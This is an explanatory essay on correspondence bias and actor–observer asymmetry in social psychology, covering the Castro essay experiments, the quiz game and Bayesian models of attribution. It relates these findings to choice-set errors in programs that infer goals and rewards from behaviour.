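# Correspondence bias and actor–observer asymmetry as precedents for machines that misread goals

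## Inferring why someone acted

In social psychology, attribution is the process of working out why another person did something. A driver brakes hard, and a passenger decides either that the driver is nervous or that something ran into the road. Nervousness would be a disposition, a lasting property of the actor such as a trait, attitude or ability. Something in the road would be part of the situation, which is everything outside the actor that shapes the act, including available options, obstacles, orders and rewards.

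Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that observers often infer a disposition from an act even when the situation alone can explain it. They call this correspondence bias because the inferred disposition corresponds to the behaviour. Some computer programs similarly estimate what a person wants from what the person does, often with little information about the person's circumstances. The human experiments may therefore help predict how such programs go wrong. We start with a study of essays about Fidel Castro.

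### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested a theory that Edward Jones had published with Keith Davis two years earlier. According to the theory, an act is informative about the actor if the actor chose it freely and few other people would have done it. Jones and Harris therefore predicted that learning whether a speaker chose a position should matter a lot to judgments of the speaker's views when the position is unpopular, and barely matter when nearly everyone holds it.

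Support for Castro was unpopular among Duke University students at the time. Fifty-one of them each read an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, which the experimenter presented as another student's answer in a political science exam. The essays were deliberately mediocre, with familiar arguments, spelling mistakes and crossings-out. Each essay appeared below one of three versions of the exam question, which required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, required the writer to criticise it, or allowed either.

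The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude. They went through ten statements about Castro and Cuba and marked, on a seven-point scale, how far the writer would really agree with each. Totals could run from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro). The readers' own attitudes, on the same scale, averaged 32.23. These were their mean estimates of the writer:

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
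|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The study is famous for the result in the bottom row. If the exam question fully explains which side an essay takes, readers can't infer the writer's opinion from that side. Readers of the two assigned essays should therefore have given roughly the same estimate, but their estimates were 21 points apart. The writer was fictional, so there was no real opinion to check the estimates against, but this comparison doesn't require one.

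The readers did give the assignment some weight. Psychologists call it discounting when an observer gives one possible cause less credit because another is present. The assignment halved the gap between the two essays, so on average these readers discounted, but only partly. They disagreed most about the assigned pro-Castro essay, for which their estimates had a variance of 147.65, more than eight times that of any other group. Jones and Harris took this to mean that some readers went mostly by the essay, while others dismissed it almost entirely because of the assignment.

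The prediction failed. Having a choice moved the estimate by about 15 points for the pro-Castro essay and about 5 for the anti-Castro essay, which is the predicted direction, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Later accounts tend to simplify this history. In *The Correspondence Bias*, a long review of the field, Gilbert and Malone (1995) write that Jones and Harris predicted observers would infer nothing from a fully constrained actor. Jones and Harris did hold something like that view about extreme cases, such as a person who reads out a prepared speech. But their stated hypothesis concerned popular and unpopular opinions, and their best-known result was a by-product.

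### Repeating the essay study

Jones and Harris worried that some readers might have missed the exam instruction and that others might not have believed the cover story. For a second experiment they recruited 97 students and turned the essay into the opening statement of a college debate, where people routinely argue for things they do not believe. The team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose it. This time the experimenters checked that readers had understood who chose the side. Those who read the assigned pro-Castro statement rated the debater's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

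Readers still judged the debater assigned to defend Castro to be more pro-Castro (41.33) than the one assigned to attack him (23.74). The results also fit the original prediction better, since choice moved the estimate by 16 points for the pro-Castro statement and by less than one point for the anti-Castro statement. Some participants first had to write an essay on an assigned side themselves, which ought to have reminded them what an assignment feels like, but it made no systematic difference to their estimates.

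Five groups in the same experiment read a balanced statement instead. A debater who is ordered to attack Castro but gives a balanced statement is presumably reluctant to attack him, so readers should infer some sympathy. They did to a degree, rating his sympathy for Castro at about 40, compared with 33 for a debater who gave a balanced statement under orders to defend Castro. Oddly, they saw the debater who avoided an order to attack Castro as no more sympathetic to him than one who obeyed an order to defend him. Jones and Harris read this as further evidence that people give orders too little weight.

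The third experiment changed the topic to racial segregation and the essay to a tape-recorded speech, with 121 male students in the analysis. Because a writer who invents good arguments for a position might seem to favor it somewhat, the speaker on the tape was this time given a list of ready-made arguments, though he could still select and arrange them. Half the students heard a speaker from New Jersey and half a speaker from Georgia. For both accents, which side the speech took again had a large effect on estimates of the assigned speaker's attitude. The prediction about unpopular opinions held for the Northerner but failed for the Southerner, perhaps because, as Jones and Harris suggested, students had no firm expectation of what a Southern student would think.

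According to Gilbert and Malone, dozens of careful replications and extensions over the following decade made it unlikely that misunderstood instructions or unrealistic essays explained the effect. Gilbert and Malone also cite papers that disagree.

*Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) followed the procedure of the first Castro experiment with 145 college students in the Philippines. The essays concerned the country's Reproductive Health Law, which had passed four months before data collection and was still bitterly disputed in public. The attitude scale again ran from 10 to 70, with higher scores favouring the law. Readers rated the writer of an assigned essay at 52.75 if it defended the law and 31.50 if it criticised it. When writers chose their own side, the ratings were 53.97 and 33.31.

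So the pattern appeared again. What did not appear was any discounting. The direction of the essay had a very large effect, while the effect of choice was small and not significant (p = .358). Setting the gaps from all these experiments side by side helps to show what happened:

| Experiment | Gap, actor chose the side | Gap, side assigned | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, Castro exam essay | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
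| Jones and Harris, Castro debate | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Jones and Harris, segregation speech, Northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Jones and Harris, segregation speech, Southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |
| Nalipay, Reproductive Health Law | 20.7 | 21.3 | 103% |

The segregation scale is longer than the others (15 to 105), so only the last column allows a comparison across all five rows. Assigning a position removed roughly half the gap in each of the 1967 experiments, but none of it in Nalipay's. The gap for assigned essays in the Philippines was still almost identical to the one in the first Castro experiment. The results differ because the Filipino students inferred much less from freely written essays than the Duke students had.

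One possible reason is the wording of the instructions. The 1967 exam question explicitly let free writers defend or criticise Castro's Cuba. The instruction in Nalipay's free condition asked for an essay "regarding" the law, as if opening a debate, and did not mention a choice of side. Students may not have seen that writer as especially free. Nalipay checked that they understood the writer's instructions, but reports no rating of how much choice they thought the writer had. The study is decent evidence that people in another country, fifty years later, also read attitudes into assigned essays, but only weak evidence that they make no allowance for the writer's lack of choice.

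Nalipay also cites studies that found the effect in people other than American undergraduates. Bauman and Skitka found it in the general American population in 2010, though it was weaker than among students. Krull and colleagues found it in both individualist and collectivist cultures in 1999.

### The quiz game

Abilities, like attitudes, are dispositions. The best-known experiment on abilities is a quiz game that Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran in 1977. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992), a master's thesis built around the same game, describes the experiment in detail.

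University students were paired and randomly assigned to be questioner or contestant. The questioner made up ten challenging general-knowledge questions and put them to the contestant, who got about four right on average. Both players then rated their own and each other's general knowledge compared with other students. In a second experiment, observers also rated the players.

The game gives the questioner a large advantage. Questioners can choose topics they know well and never have to show what they don't know, while contestants have to reveal gaps in their knowledge in public. Because the roles were assigned at random, questioners made a good showing mostly because of their role.

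The three groups saw this very differently:

| Who rated | Rating of the questioner | Rating of the contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | average | average |
| Contestants | well above average | well below average |
| Observers | exceptional | average |

Questioners judged both players' knowledge roughly accurately. Observers judged the contestant reasonably but wrongly credited the questioner with exceptional knowledge. Contestants also overrated the questioner in this way, and they underrated themselves.

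Researchers have repeated the game with variations and found some limits to the effect. Russell describes a 1985 experiment by Davies in which some participants learned before the quiz that the experimenter had supplied the questions. They did not overrate the questioner. Participants who learned this only afterwards still overrated the questioner, but by less. In 1981, Sumpton and Gregson found the usual difference in ratings of general knowledge, but almost none when they asked about fields the quiz had not covered. This weakens the idea that observers conclude the questioner is cleverer in general. Russell's own study, with 100 students, varied both the source of the questions and the contestant's score. The effect disappeared when the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant got six out of ten.

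*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reports a successful Australian replication and suggests another explanation, that contestants may have been following a norm of modesty when they praised the questioner. This could well account for some of the contestants' ratings, but it explains much less of the observers' ratings, because observers had no performance of their own to be modest about. Whether the observers were reasoning badly is a separate dispute, and Walker, Christenfeld and Vul argue in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* that they were not.

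### A pattern, an explanation and a comparison

Writers on these experiments use several names loosely, and it is worth pulling them apart.

Correspondence bias is an observed pattern in which people infer a disposition that matches someone's act when the situation can explain the act. The term does not imply a particular cause for this pattern.

The fundamental attribution error is one explanation of correspondence bias. Ross coined the phrase in 1977 for people's tendency to underestimate the power of situations. On this account, readers of the Castro essays did not realise how strongly an instruction from a teacher or debate coach moves a student, so they treated a tightly constrained writer as a lightly constrained one. Russell and Nalipay both use the two terms interchangeably, as many textbooks do. Gilbert and Malone have good reason to keep them separate. An observer who never hears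 about the coach's instruction will probably take the essay at face value, and so show correspondence bias without having underestimated the power of the situation.

The actor–observer asymmetry, which Jones and Nisbett proposed in 1972, is the claim that people explain their own acts by situations and other people's acts by dispositions. An essay experiment cannot test this because it has readers but no real writer to ask. The quiz game has both actors and observers, and Ross and his co-authors thought that it supported Jones and Nisbett. The questioners fit the claim, since they seem to have attributed their impressive showing to their role. But the contestants blamed their own ignorance for a poor score, even though they had an excellent situational excuse. A later meta-analysis of the asymmetry found an average close to zero, so evidence for correspondence bias should not count as evidence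 for the asymmetry as well.

### From act to disposition, step by step

Gilbert and Malone, who break the observer's task into stages, start by comparing it to working out what is inside a balloon. If the balloon rises on a windy day, the wind may be lifting it, so the rise alone doesn't show that it contains helium. The observer has to subtract the effect of the wind. Judging a person likewise requires subtracting the effect of the situation.

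The main example is a hostage who makes anti-American remarks. First, the observer has to perceive the situation, in which a terrorist is threatening the hostage. Then the observer forms an expectation about behaviour in that situation, such as that most people would say whatever keeps them alive. Next, the observer perceives the remarks themselves and how strong they are. Finally, the observer compares the remarks with the expectation. If they are no stronger than expected, the observer should conclude nothing about the hostage's politics. If they go further than the threat seems to require, the observer infers that the hostage has some sympathy with the terrorists' cause.

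The same steps apply to an assigned pro-Castro essay. A reader notices the instruction, expects a student to follow it, reads a moderately persuasive defence of Castro, and finds that the instruction fully explains it. The reader's estimate of the writer's attitude toward Castro would therefore not change.

The four stages of this sequence don't include correction, which comes from earlier work by Daniel Gilbert and other colleagues that Russell summarises. In that model, the observer first identifies the act, then infers a matching disposition, and only then adjusts the inference for the situation. The first two steps take little effort, but the adjustment takes deliberate effort, and a distraction can easily disrupt it. The order matters because an observer who has not yet thought about the situation has no conclusion in the hostage sequence, but already has a dispositional one in the model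 with correction.

Putting the two together gives five steps: perceive the situation, form an expectation, perceive the act, infer a disposition, correct for the situation. Gilbert and Malone name four things that can go wrong along the way:

- lack of awareness of the situation
- unrealistic expectations about behaviour in it
- inflated categorisation of the act
- incomplete correction

They argue more broadly that correspondence bias is several phenomena that look alike. They think psychologists spent decades disagreeing about its cause because different researchers were often studying different failures. In the Castro results, for example, when a reader puts the assigned writer at 44, we can't tell from the number alone which step failed, or whether several did.

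### Programs that infer goals

Programs that observe behaviour go through the same steps, but their designers decide in advance how each step works. An example set in a kitchen can illustrate the two approaches that matter most here.

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an actor is trying to achieve from the actions seen so far. Given these actions and a set of possible goals, a program outputs the most likely goal or a probability for each one. One method matches the actions against a list of known plans, called a plan library. Suppose the library for a kitchen contains plans for making tea and making coffee. Each consists of boiling water, fetching a cup and opening the corresponding tin. After Anna boils water and fetches a cup, both goals are still possible. When she opens the tea tin, the program outputs making tea as her goal.

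That answer is correct as far as it goes. It covers one morning, and it does not say whether Anna likes tea.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what is worth having, from an actor's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse program takes a record of what the actor did in various circumstances, along with assumptions about which options were open and how well the actor chooses, and calculates how much the actor values different things. Its users normally assume that these values will hold in new situations too, which makes a reward function similar to what psychologists call a disposition.

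People do not always pick their favourite option, so these programs need some allowance for inconsistency. A common one is the model of noisily rational choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain. For Anna's two drinks it gives

P(tea) = exp(β × R_tea) / [exp(β × R_tea) + exp(β × R_coffee)]

where R_tea and R_coffee are the rewards and β measures how consistently Anna picks the better option. With β at zero she chooses at random. With a very high β she nearly always takes the drink she prefers.

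Suppose the program records ten mornings on which Anna makes tea nine times and coffee once. The best-fitting values make P(tea) equal to 0.9, which requires β × (R_tea − R_coffee) to equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If the designers set β to 1, the program estimates that tea is worth about 2.2 units more to Anna than coffee, and it might then stock more tea than coffee.

Suppose that the coffee tin was empty on the nine mornings when Anna had tea. On the one morning when she could have had either, she had coffee. That choice is weak evidence that she prefers coffee, but the program concluded that she prefers tea. This error is goal misattribution, which means inferring that an actor wants something they don't want, when the act had another cause. The program calculated correctly but used the wrong choice set, the list of options it assumed Anna had.

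With the right choice set, the same formula would have given those nine mornings no weight. If tea is the only option, its probability is 1 whatever the rewards are, so making tea is no evidence about whether Anna prefers it. The students at Duke, by contrast, knew about the assignment and still let the essay influence their estimates.

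## When constrained behaviour is still evidence of disposition

Psychologists have usually called the Duke students' inference from the assigned essays a mistake. Simple probability theory shows that whether it was one depends on how strongly an instruction binds the people who receive it.

### The argument that observers err

The case against the observers rests on a rule about causes, which Gilbert and Malone trace to Jones and Davis's 1965 theory and to later work by the psychologist Harold Kelley. According to the rule, someone who sees a strong enough outside force pushing an actor towards an act should not infer that the actor was inclined to do it anyway. For the assigned pro-Castro essay, the reasoning goes like this:

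1. The exam question was enough to make any student defend Castro, whatever the student thought of him.
2. Supporters and opponents of Castro were therefore equally likely to write the essay.
3. An act that is equally likely from both groups is no evidence about which group the writer belongs to.

A reader should therefore finish the essay with the same opinion of the writer as before.

The logic is sound and fits some cases. In *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*, Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) give the example of a phone that won't charge. Either the phone is broken or the socket is dead, and an owner who learns that the socket is dead no longer has a reason to worry about the phone. In *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (2022), they accept that a pro-Castro essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison would not show that its author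 supported Castro.

Gilbert and Malone call any departure from a rational baseline an error, whether or not it does harm and whether or not the observer is to blame. That is a reasonable use of the word, but which inferences count as errors then depends on the baseline, and they describe it inconsistently. They first write that an observer can't draw unequivocal conclusions about the convictions of a politician who is facing a roomful of opinionated voters. A few lines later, they call dispositional inferences "logically unwarranted" whenever people do exactly what the situation demands. The first claim is much weaker, because a reader who can't be sure what a writer thinks may still have some reason to lean one way.

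Walker and colleagues note that Kelley expected discounting to be complete only under certain causal arrangements, such as when either cause alone would have produced the act. When an act needs both causes, knowing that one was present is no reason to dismiss the other.

### Instructions that mostly work

Step 1 is the weak one. In 1995 the psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed that when a situation makes an act likely without guaranteeing it, an observer who sees the act should still raise the probability that the actor has a matching disposition.

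Suppose that 30 students in a class of 100 support Castro, and a teacher tells all 100 to write an essay defending him. All 30 supporters do so, as do 56 of the 70 opponents. The other 14 refuse or write something else. The teacher now has 86 pro-Castro essays, and supporters wrote 30 of them, or 35%. A reader who knows all this and picks up one of these essays should raise their estimate that its writer supports Castro from 30% to 35%. The essay is evidence of the writer's view because 14 opponents did not write one. If every opponent had obeyed, the estimate should have stayed at 30%.

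Most real situations leave some room of this kind. Walker and colleagues point out that even prisoners sometimes escape, and cite a 1980 study by Steven Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in support of a controversial school policy.

Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, sets out more exactly what it would take for an assigned essay to be worthless as evidence. Building on Morris and Larrick, he writes the probability that the author holds an attitude as a product of three factors:

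P(attitude | essay, circumstances) = P(attitude) × [P(circumstances | attitude) / P(circumstances)] × [P(essay | attitude, circumstances) / P(essay | circumstances)]

The first factor is how common the attitude is to begin with. The second is above 1 if people with the attitude are more likely than others to end up in these circumstances, and the third is above 1 if, once there, they are more likely than others to write this essay. When the second and third factors both equal 1, the essay doesn't change how likely it is that the writer holds the attitude.

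The second factor equals 1 only if whoever assigned the sides ignored the students' opinions. Readers could not always be sure of this. The debate adviser in Jones and Harris's second experiment might well have given the pro-Castro side to a student who didn't mind defending it, and a reader who suspected this had a legitimate reason to infer some sympathy. The third factor equals 1 when supporters and opponents are equally likely to follow the instruction. Not everyone has to obey, since the essay would also be uninformative if 80% of each group did. But people usually find it easier to argue for what they already believe, so supporters may be more likely to comply.

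### The museum donation

Morris and Larrick treated attitudes and situations as either present or absent, whereas Walker and colleagues let both vary in strength. In their main example, a visitor to a free museum puts money into a donation jar, perhaps while a guide watches, and an observer wonders how generous the visitor is.

Let *d* be the visitor's generosity and *s* the strength of the situation. A positive number encourages giving and a negative one discourages it. If *a* is the probability that this visitor donates, the model is

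log[a / (1 − a)] = s + d

The fraction a / (1 − a) is the odds of a donation, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Taking the logarithm turns the odds into a number that can have any value, which is why *s* and *d* can simply add up. Solving for the probability gives

a = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s + d))]

When the situation favours neither donating nor refusing, *s* is 0. A visitor with *d* = 0 then donates half the time, and a visitor with *d* = 1 donates 73% of the time. If a watchful guide raises that 73% to 92%, the guide's presence has increased *s* from 0 to 1.5.

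The formula for Anna's choice between tea and coffee has the same form. Her log odds of making tea are β × (R_tea − R_coffee), which corresponds to *d*. The formula has no term for the situation.

The observer sees the donation, knows the situation and has to work back to *d*. This requires a prior, meaning a belief about how generosity varies among visitors before anyone has done anything. Walker and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of visitors fall between −1 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives the updated belief:

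p(d | donation, s) = P(donation | d, s) × p(d) / P(donation | s)

In words, the observer takes each level of generosity, multiplies how common it is by how likely such a visitor was to donate, and divides by the share of all visitors who donate. The mean of the resulting distribution serves as the observer's estimate. These are the results for three situations:

| Situation | s | Share of visitors who donate | Estimated generosity of a donor | Figure printed by Walker and colleagues |
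|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jar is missing | −3 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| No pressure either way | 0 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The guide pleads that the museum may close | 3 | 93% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The fourth column comes from solving the equations numerically, and it differs slightly from the printed figures but shows the same pattern. Someone who goes out of their way to give money when there isn't even a jar is probably generous. Someone who gives after a desperate plea is probably about average, though the estimate is still slightly above zero.

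Visitors' generosity averages 0 overall. The 7% who walk past the pleading guide without donating average −0.86, so the 93% who donate must average a little more than 0. An observer who learns something from a refusal must therefore also learn something from a donation, though much less when nearly everyone donates. The estimate for a donor is exactly 0 only when no one would refuse.

### A sound reasoner with the wrong situation

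Suppose the guide did plead with the visitor, but the observer was across the room and didn't hear. The true *s* is 3, but the observer assumes it is 0. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly and estimates the visitor's generosity at 0.41, when the correct estimate is 0.06.

This observer shows fairly severe correspondence bias without having reasoned badly at all. The same is true of the program that inferred that Anna preferred tea. The coffee tin was empty, so the pressure towards tea was unlimited, but the program assumed there was none.

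Smaller mistakes about the situation also matter. An observer who hears the plea but puts *s* at 2 thinks a visitor of average generosity would give 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. That observer's estimate is 0.14, which is still low but about double the correct value.

The four failures that Gilbert and Malone list fit this model well. An observer who is unaware of the situation, or has unrealistic expectations about behaviour in it, has the wrong *s*. In inflated categorisation, the observer gets the act wrong, for example by remembering a coin as a banknote. Incomplete correction is the only one of the four in which the observer has the right inputs but combines them badly. The Castro readers' estimates alone can't show that they made this mistake, because readers who thought people could resist the instruction could have reached the same numbers by perfect reasoning.

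Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study to check whether the readers' beliefs were consistent with each other. They also asked participants to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write a pro-Castro essay under orders. As Walker and colleagues report it, participants expected instructions to produce the essay about 85% of the time, and their judgments of the writer were consistent with that estimate. Morris and Larrick's paper has had less influence than it deserves. Gilbert and Malone's review, published the same year, had eight times as many citations by 2022.

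Consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Jennings distinguishes internal consistency from external validity, and thinks observers probably meet the first standard but fail the second. His evidence for the failure comes from experiments in which participants rated essays that other participants had written under constraint. The ratings matched the essays better than they matched the writers' self-reported attitudes. This is better evidence of error than the original Castro result, which had no real writer to compare with.

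Walker and colleagues criticise Jennings's approach for making observers look rational by giving them a mistaken belief about situations, which they think merely restates correspondence bias in the language of probability. They have a point, but their own defence has a similar gap. They allow that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure and argue that such mistakes would not be fundamental errors of social reasoning. But observers who reason well from a misjudgement of the pressure can still be wrong about what the actor is like. Ross's fundamental attribution error was a claim that people underestimate situations, and showing that observers can use Bayes' rule doesn't refute it.

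### Fitting the Castro essays

To apply the model to Jones and Harris's first experiment, Walker and colleagues had to choose values that nobody had measured in 1967. They set *s* to 0 for writers who chose their side. For assigned writers, they set it to 2 in the direction of the assignment, so a writer with no opinion would comply about 88% of the time. They assumed attitudes to Castro centred on neutral, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and converted the model's estimates to the 10–70 scale with a logistic formula.

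Working through their equations with these settings gives the following ratings:

| | Readers in 1967 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to defend Castro | 60 | 60 |
| Chose to attack Castro | 17 | 20 |
| Told to defend Castro | 44 | 52 |
| Told to attack Castro | 23 | 28 |

The model reproduces the famous result that assignment shrinks the gap between the two essays without removing it. The gap falls from 40 points to 25 in the model and from 42 to 21 among the readers. The model is least accurate on the assigned pro-Castro essay, which it rates 8 points too high. The neutral prior is one likely reason, because readers knew that few students supported Castro. The 2015 version uses a prior in which readers expect about 70% of people to oppose him, which would lower the estimate.

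The 88% compliance rate is for a writer with no opinion, but the model assumes that many students have strong ones. Averaged over all students, the model's rate is 74%, while Morris and Larrick's participants expected 85%. If they had students in general in mind, *s* has to rise to about 3.2 to match their estimate, which reduces the model's gap between the two assigned essays to about 16 points. The actual readers' gap was 21. On these assumptions, a sound reasoner would have made most, but not all, of the inference that psychologists called an error. The remaining 5 points aren't good evidence of bias, because a different spread of attitudes would change the model's figure.

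Walker and colleagues argue that the general pattern holds under almost any sensible choice of settings. They do not claim a precise fit or estimate the settings from the data, since several combinations would do about equally well and no one knows how readers translated their beliefs into marks on a scale. By their calculations, the bias nearly disappears only when the situation is about four times as strong as the typical variation in disposition. With a standard deviation of 1, more than 98% of neutral people would have to comply.

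The model also accounts for two results that Jones and three colleagues published in 1971, both about essays on legalising marijuana. In one experiment, readers first saw faked questionnaire answers that made the writer look conservative or liberal. When the essay took the side readers expected, it made little difference whether the writer had chosen that side, but they gave a surprising essay more weight if the writer had chosen the side. This is close to what Jones and Harris had originally predicted about unpopular opinions. A sound reasoner does the same, because an expected essay adds little to what the reader already believed about the writer.

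The other experiment varied the strength of the essays. Readers who thought the writer had chosen freely inferred more extreme attitudes from stronger essays. But if the writer had been ordered to support legalisation and the essay was weak, they concluded that the writer probably opposed it. Walker and colleagues compare this to a lukewarm letter of recommendation. Most people will write a letter when asked, so its enthusiasm is much better evidence of their opinion than the fact that they wrote it. In the model, a neutral writer under instructions should produce an essay stronger than about 80% of possible essays. An essay stronger than only 60% suggests that the writer opposed the assigned position.

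For this last case, the standard deviation of attitudes was changed from 2.5 to 1 and the strength of the instruction from 2 to 1.38. The changes may be harmless, but they make the agreement with the data less impressive than it would be with one set of numbers throughout.

A coin-tossing game offers a better test because the experimenters measured the situation separately. In 2021, Walker and Vul asked one group of people to estimate what proportion of players could toss a coin from five feet away into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. A second group watched players succeed or fail and judged their skill. These judgments fitted what the model predicted from the first group's estimates. No one measured the actual success rates, so the estimates could have been wrong, but at least they did not come from the people whose judgments were being tested.

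### Known attitudes and unseen pressure

If people habitually attribute behaviour to dispositions, an observer who already knows the actor's attitude should be satisfied with that attitude as an explanation of the behaviour. Quattrone tested this in two experiments with 112 undergraduates (*Overattribution and unit formation*, 1982).

*The Role of Applicability in the Emergence of the Overattribution Bias* (Leyens, Yzerbyt and Corneille, 1996) describes a study in which Quattrone drew participants' attention to the situation by suggesting that features of an experiment might influence the people taking part. The participants then read an essay for or against legalising marijuana by an author who had been free to take either side. Half learned that the author had no opinion on the subject, and the rest learned that the author strongly believed what the essay said.

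Participants rated the pressure on the author from −15 (to oppose legalisation) to 15 (to favour it). Unsurprisingly, those who thought the author had no opinion saw pressure towards the side the essay took. Those who knew that the author fully agreed with the essay also saw pressure towards that side, but less of it.

This is the reverse of the Castro result, since Quattrone's readers knew the attitude and still inferred some pressure. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always favour dispositions. Walker and colleagues derive it from their equation by treating *d* as known and *s* as unknown. An author with *d* = 1 would write a matching essay only 73% of the time without pressure, so a matching essay is weak evidence of pressure.

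Quattrone instead explained the mirror result by anchoring and adjustment. People start with whatever they are paying attention to, which is usually the actor but in his experiments was the situation, and then adjust too little for everything else they know. This account also predicts partial discounting in both directions, so the mirror result can't decide between it and the probabilistic one. Quattrone also found that readers inferred the pressure but the essay writers did not. This need not count against Walker and colleagues, because the writers had been in the situation themselves and had much less to guess about.

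Observers could also produce the right pattern by making two errors. They might believe that the instruction completely determines the essay, and then fail to discount the essay as that belief requires. Walker and colleagues reject this explanation as less plausible because it requires two mistakes and theirs requires none. Morris and Larrick's measurements give a stronger reason to doubt it, since their participants did not believe that instructions always work.

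### Results outside the model

Walker and colleagues leave out the quiz game because their model deals with one actor at a time, and the game has two whose performances depend on each other. They also leave out experiments in which a distraction leads observers to infer stronger dispositions because, they say, these presuppose the bias and study the process behind it.

The second omission is a bigger problem than they allow. If a distracted observer and an attentive one read the same essay, know the same facts and reach different conclusions, they can't both be right. The distracted observer may have missed the instruction, in which case only *s* is wrong. But if both noticed it, the distraction must have interfered with the distracted observer's use of it, which looks a lot like incomplete correction.

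Leyens and colleagues report another finding that the model does not obviously predict. In one study, Belgian participants read an essay on euthanasia whose writer had not chosen which side to argue. The experimenters said the writer came from a group selected either for emotional stability or instability, or for being reserved or assertive. Earlier tests had shown that people thought emotional stability could explain someone's view of euthanasia, while reserve or assertiveness could not. Readers inferred an attitude from the essay only when they were told the group had been selected for emotional stability or instability.

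The constraint on the essay was the same in both cases, so a sound reasoner should have made roughly the same inference from it. Leyens and colleagues think that when people's information seems irrelevant to the question, they decline to judge and mark the middle of the scale. If so, a midpoint rating can mean either that the reader had no basis for an answer or that they judged the person to be neutral, and some readers who appear to discount perfectly may not be discounting at all.

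### Situations that work through dispositions

John Sabini and two colleagues argued in 2001 that dividing the causes of an act between the actor and the situation is confused. In Walker and colleagues' summary of the objection, a situation usually affects people through something in them. The instruction to defend Castro matters because it sets one disposition against another. A student may obey out of a wish to please the experimenter, and that wish is as much a disposition as an opinion of Castro is.

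In the museum, the guide's plea has no effect on a visitor who doesn't care what guides think. The equation omits this difference because it gives everyone in the same situation the same *s*. If people differ in how much disapproval bothers them, a donation after the plea is evidence of both generosity and fear of embarrassment, and an observer who considers only generosity may overestimate it.

Sabini's point is good, but the old distinction is still useful because an observer usually wants to know what someone will do next, and the two traits predict different behaviour. A generous visitor will probably give again when the room is empty, while one who gave to avoid the guide's disapproval probably won't.

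## Options the actor did not have

An observer can allow for a guide's plea or a teacher's instruction only if they know about it. Gilbert and Malone call this the invisibility problem. Observers can see what someone does, but many of the forces on people have no physical form. Audience pressure exists only in the mind of the speaker who feels it. A parent's threat may shape a child's behaviour long afterwards, when the parent is absent. Even forces that are present can be easy to miss. People return a smile almost by reflex, so an observer who sees only the returned smile may attribute it to a cheerful character.

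Experimenters avoid the problem by telling participants about the constraint, but people observing everyday behaviour are rarely told. Gilbert and Malone suspect that not knowing about the situation may even be the main cause of correspondence bias. Gustav Ichheiser wrote in 1949 that privileged people had failed to understand others living in an "invisible jail", and Gilbert and Malone apply that image to the contestants in the quiz game.

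They also point out that situations constrain people in two very different ways. Some constraints remove options. A contestant who doesn't know an answer can't give it, whatever the contestant wants or believes. Other constraints leave the options in place and change their payoffs. A debater whose coach assigns the pro-Castro side can still attack Castro, but only by annoying the coach and risking public embarrassment. (With payoffs it also matters how the actor understood them, which is a separate problem.)

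Obeying an order is therefore still weak evidence of agreement, while taking the only option available is no evidence at all.

### One term too many

The formula for Anna's tea and coffee extends to any number of options. If *C* is the choice set and R(a) is the reward from option *a*, noisily rational choice gives

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(c)), summing over every option *c* in *C*

The numerator depends only on what the actor did, while the denominator is a sum over everything the observer thinks the actor could have done. A constraint that changes payoffs alters the size of some terms in that sum. A constraint that removes an option deletes its term, so an observer who misses the constraint includes one term too many.

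Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the mistake with a shopper buying peanuts. The store stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

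Suppose the observer considers two explanations. Either the shopper likes packaging, and the flashy pack is worth 2 units more to her than the plain one, or she likes contents, and the flashy pack is worth 2 units less. The observer starts with even odds and sets β to 1. If she saw both packs, a shopper who likes packaging would buy the flashy one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. A shopper who likes contents would buy it with probability 1 / (e² + 1), or 12%. One purchase of the flashy pack therefore raises the observer's probability that she likes packaging from 50% to 88%.

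In the true choice set, the flashy pack is the only option, just as tea was Anna's only option when the coffee ran out. An observer who uses that set therefore keeps their estimate at 50%.

More data makes the error worse. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of packaging by e², or about 7.4, so after ten purchases the odds are e²⁰ to 1, or roughly 485 million to 1. The larger sample can't correct the error the way people often expect, because all ten purchases contain it.

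Much of the observer's error comes from its certainty that the shopper saw both packs. If it had instead given even odds that she never noticed the plain pack on any of her trips, it would be 63% confident that she likes packaging after one purchase, and only 56% confident after ten. Even a shopper who likes packaging would probably have bought the plain pack at least once in ten trips if she had been seeing it, so the fact that she never did suggests that she hadn't noticed it.

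A pack she didn't notice doesn't fit neatly into either of Gilbert and Malone's categories. It was on the shelf within her reach, so nothing physically stopped her from taking it. But she had no chance to consider it, so in the formula it has to be treated as an option she lacked.

### Judging a choice from a short menu

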